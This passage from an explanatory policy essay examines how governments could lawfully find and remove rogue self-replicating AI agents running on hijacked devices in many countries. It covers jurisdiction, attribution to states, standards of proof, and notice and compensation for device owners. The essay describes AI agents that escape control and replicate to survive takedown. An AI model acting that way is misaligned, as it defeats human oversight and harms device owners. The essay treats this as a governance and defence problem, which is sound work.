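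2. The hosting company suspends the server under its contract. It can do this the same day, without waiting for the prosecutors, if it believes the complaint. The programs on the devices then stop getting instructions but remain installed.
3. Police look for the customer who rented the server. The name may be false and the card stolen, in which case the trail leads to another victim.
4. Authorities in each of the thirty countries decide whether to clean the devices there. An American warrant covers devices in the United States, but a German or Brazilian device owner isn't bound by it.
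5. Somebody tells the device owners, usually through their internet providers and often only afterwards.

In practice, nobody asks most device owners for consent, and their government gives permission on their behalf through a court or a police force. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, allows police in one member country to obtain data stored in another if a person entitled to disclose it agrees. But that provision doesn't cover deleting a program from the device.

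The PlugX case shows how many countries can drop out at the fourth step. Sekoia, the company that had found the control server, saw infected machines in more than 170 countries. It let each government decide whether to send the delete command to machines on its territory. By the end of 2024, 34 countries had asked for data about their infections, but only about ten had taken part in the removal.

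Police sometimes act on computers outside their own country. In the Emotet operation, a file made by German police went to infected computers in many countries, including the United States, where the FBI cooperated. This was easier because everyone involved regarded Emotet as criminal. Governments might agree less readily about an agent whose purpose was disputed, especially if a company in one of their countries owned it.

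Civil courts can also reach across borders. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, a data-collection company based in Lithuania. Such a suit needs an identifiable company to sue, and there may be none behind a self-hosted agent running on stolen devices.

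If a government refuses to help, the other countries can block traffic from the devices on its territory, leave them alone, or enter them without permission. Blocking is the easiest to justify, because each country would be acting on its own networks. But it doesn't remove the agent, and the earlier calculations showed that a replicator needs only a few unprotected networks to survive.

### If the agent belongs to a state

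Deleting an agent could start a conflict if it belongs to another government's military, but may only annoy that government if it belongs to a criminal. The legal position also depends on whether the government sent the agent, which can be very hard to establish. In the four crisis exercises described earlier, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and so made fast attribution one of their central demands. In a real attack, a president would face the same choice with even less certainty about the facts.

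Real cases can also fall between crime and state action. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* describes a Chinese company that American and allied agencies link to the Chinese government. The agencies say it hosts infrastructure and supports hackers who use large botnets. In September 2024, the FBI used a court order to disable malware on more than 200,000 devices in a botnet the company ran. The state connection did not prevent a criminal-law operation, but the FBI was removing malware from other people's devices, which is much easier to defend than erasing an agent from a Chinese military server.

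International law allows a state to respond to another state's wrongdoing with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal. They have to be proportionate and aimed at the responsible state, so if the agent ran on hijacked devices in thirty neutral countries, the right to take countermeasures wouldn't excuse damage to those devices.

Csernatoni and Pawlak stress that states remain responsible for the operations they launch, even when an agent picks its own targets or goes further than planned. But they expect this responsibility to become much harder to prove. A government could say that its agent had escaped, and the victims might have no way to tell whether this was true.

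A quick conversation between governments might prevent the worst mistake. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. If American investigators found an apparently Chinese agent in a power company's systems, they could ask whether China knew about it and offer technical evidence. China might admit to an accident and help stop the agent, particularly if Chinese companies were also under attack, but it could also lie. The channel also leaves out the countries where the hijacked devices are, whose governments would need contacts of their own.

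### What a lawful scheme would need

A law authorising hunts should first name the authority in charge. Japan offers the closest model, because police carry out the operation and an independent commission checks it. In the American programme, the departments that run the operations also approve them. A court or commission that gains nothing from a hunt's success would be more likely to refuse a weak case.

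The standard of proof should depend on the harm a mistake would cause. An American warrant requires probable cause, which is less than proof that something is more likely than not. That may be enough to cut an agent's connection for a day, but it isn't enough to erase the agent's only memory. The broad scan in the earlier example, with its 1% precision, wouldn't meet any reasonable standard. Investigators should therefore be required to have strong evidence about the particular installation, not just a match with a suspicious type of software.

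Safeguards before an operation take time. A day spent on legal review would let a replicator that doubled every three days grow by about 26%. That delay is reasonable to avoid a mistake that could affect thousands of people. But a worm that doubled every 50 minutes would grow about twelvefold in three hours. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, the FBI has seen some human attackers go from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and it advises organisations to decide in advance who may act in an emergency.

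The best compromise is probably to allow reversible measures quickly and require more proof for permanent ones. A provider could suspend an account within minutes, or police could isolate a device, with an independent review within a day. American judges can already issue warrants by telephone, so this wouldn't always require a new procedure. Nobody should delete the agent until after the review, and whoever deletes it should first save a sealed copy of its harness and memory. If the reviewers disagreed with an emergency measure, whoever took it would have to restore the service at once.

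Most other safeguards wouldn't slow a hunt, because they apply after it has begun. The owner should receive a notice that gives the reason, names the responsible authority and explains how to object. Police can have good reasons to delay this notice, as the FBI did with PlugX, but the law should set a deadline for it. An appeal must also be able to change the outcome. American owners can ask a court to return seized property, but this is little use if police have destroyed the only copy. The café owner would also need a decision within days, before the business had to find another way to order its coffee.

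Compensation is less settled. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* raises the question of who will be liable when an approved operation has unintended effects on other people's systems. Companies in the American programme have to set aside $1 million, which the government can collect if they break their obligations. That money isn't meant for bystanders and would be far too little to compensate them. Divided among the 1.8 million No-IP customers whose service Microsoft disrupted, it would be about 56 cents each. A government that orders a hunt should pay innocent owners first and then recover the money from any contractor at fault. Otherwise, owners could wait years while the parties argued about responsibility, especially since Tang and Saadé find that existing contract and product-liability law gives only partial guidance when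 agents cause harm.

The authority should also publish its errors, including how many harmless agents it suspended or erased, how long it took to restore them and how many appeals succeeded. Announcements about botnet operations often omit even the number of devices cleaned. Without error figures, nobody outside the operation could check whether a detector that performed well in a laboratory also performed well on other people's computers. Officials could withhold technical details that would help an agent hide and still publish the totals once the operation was over.
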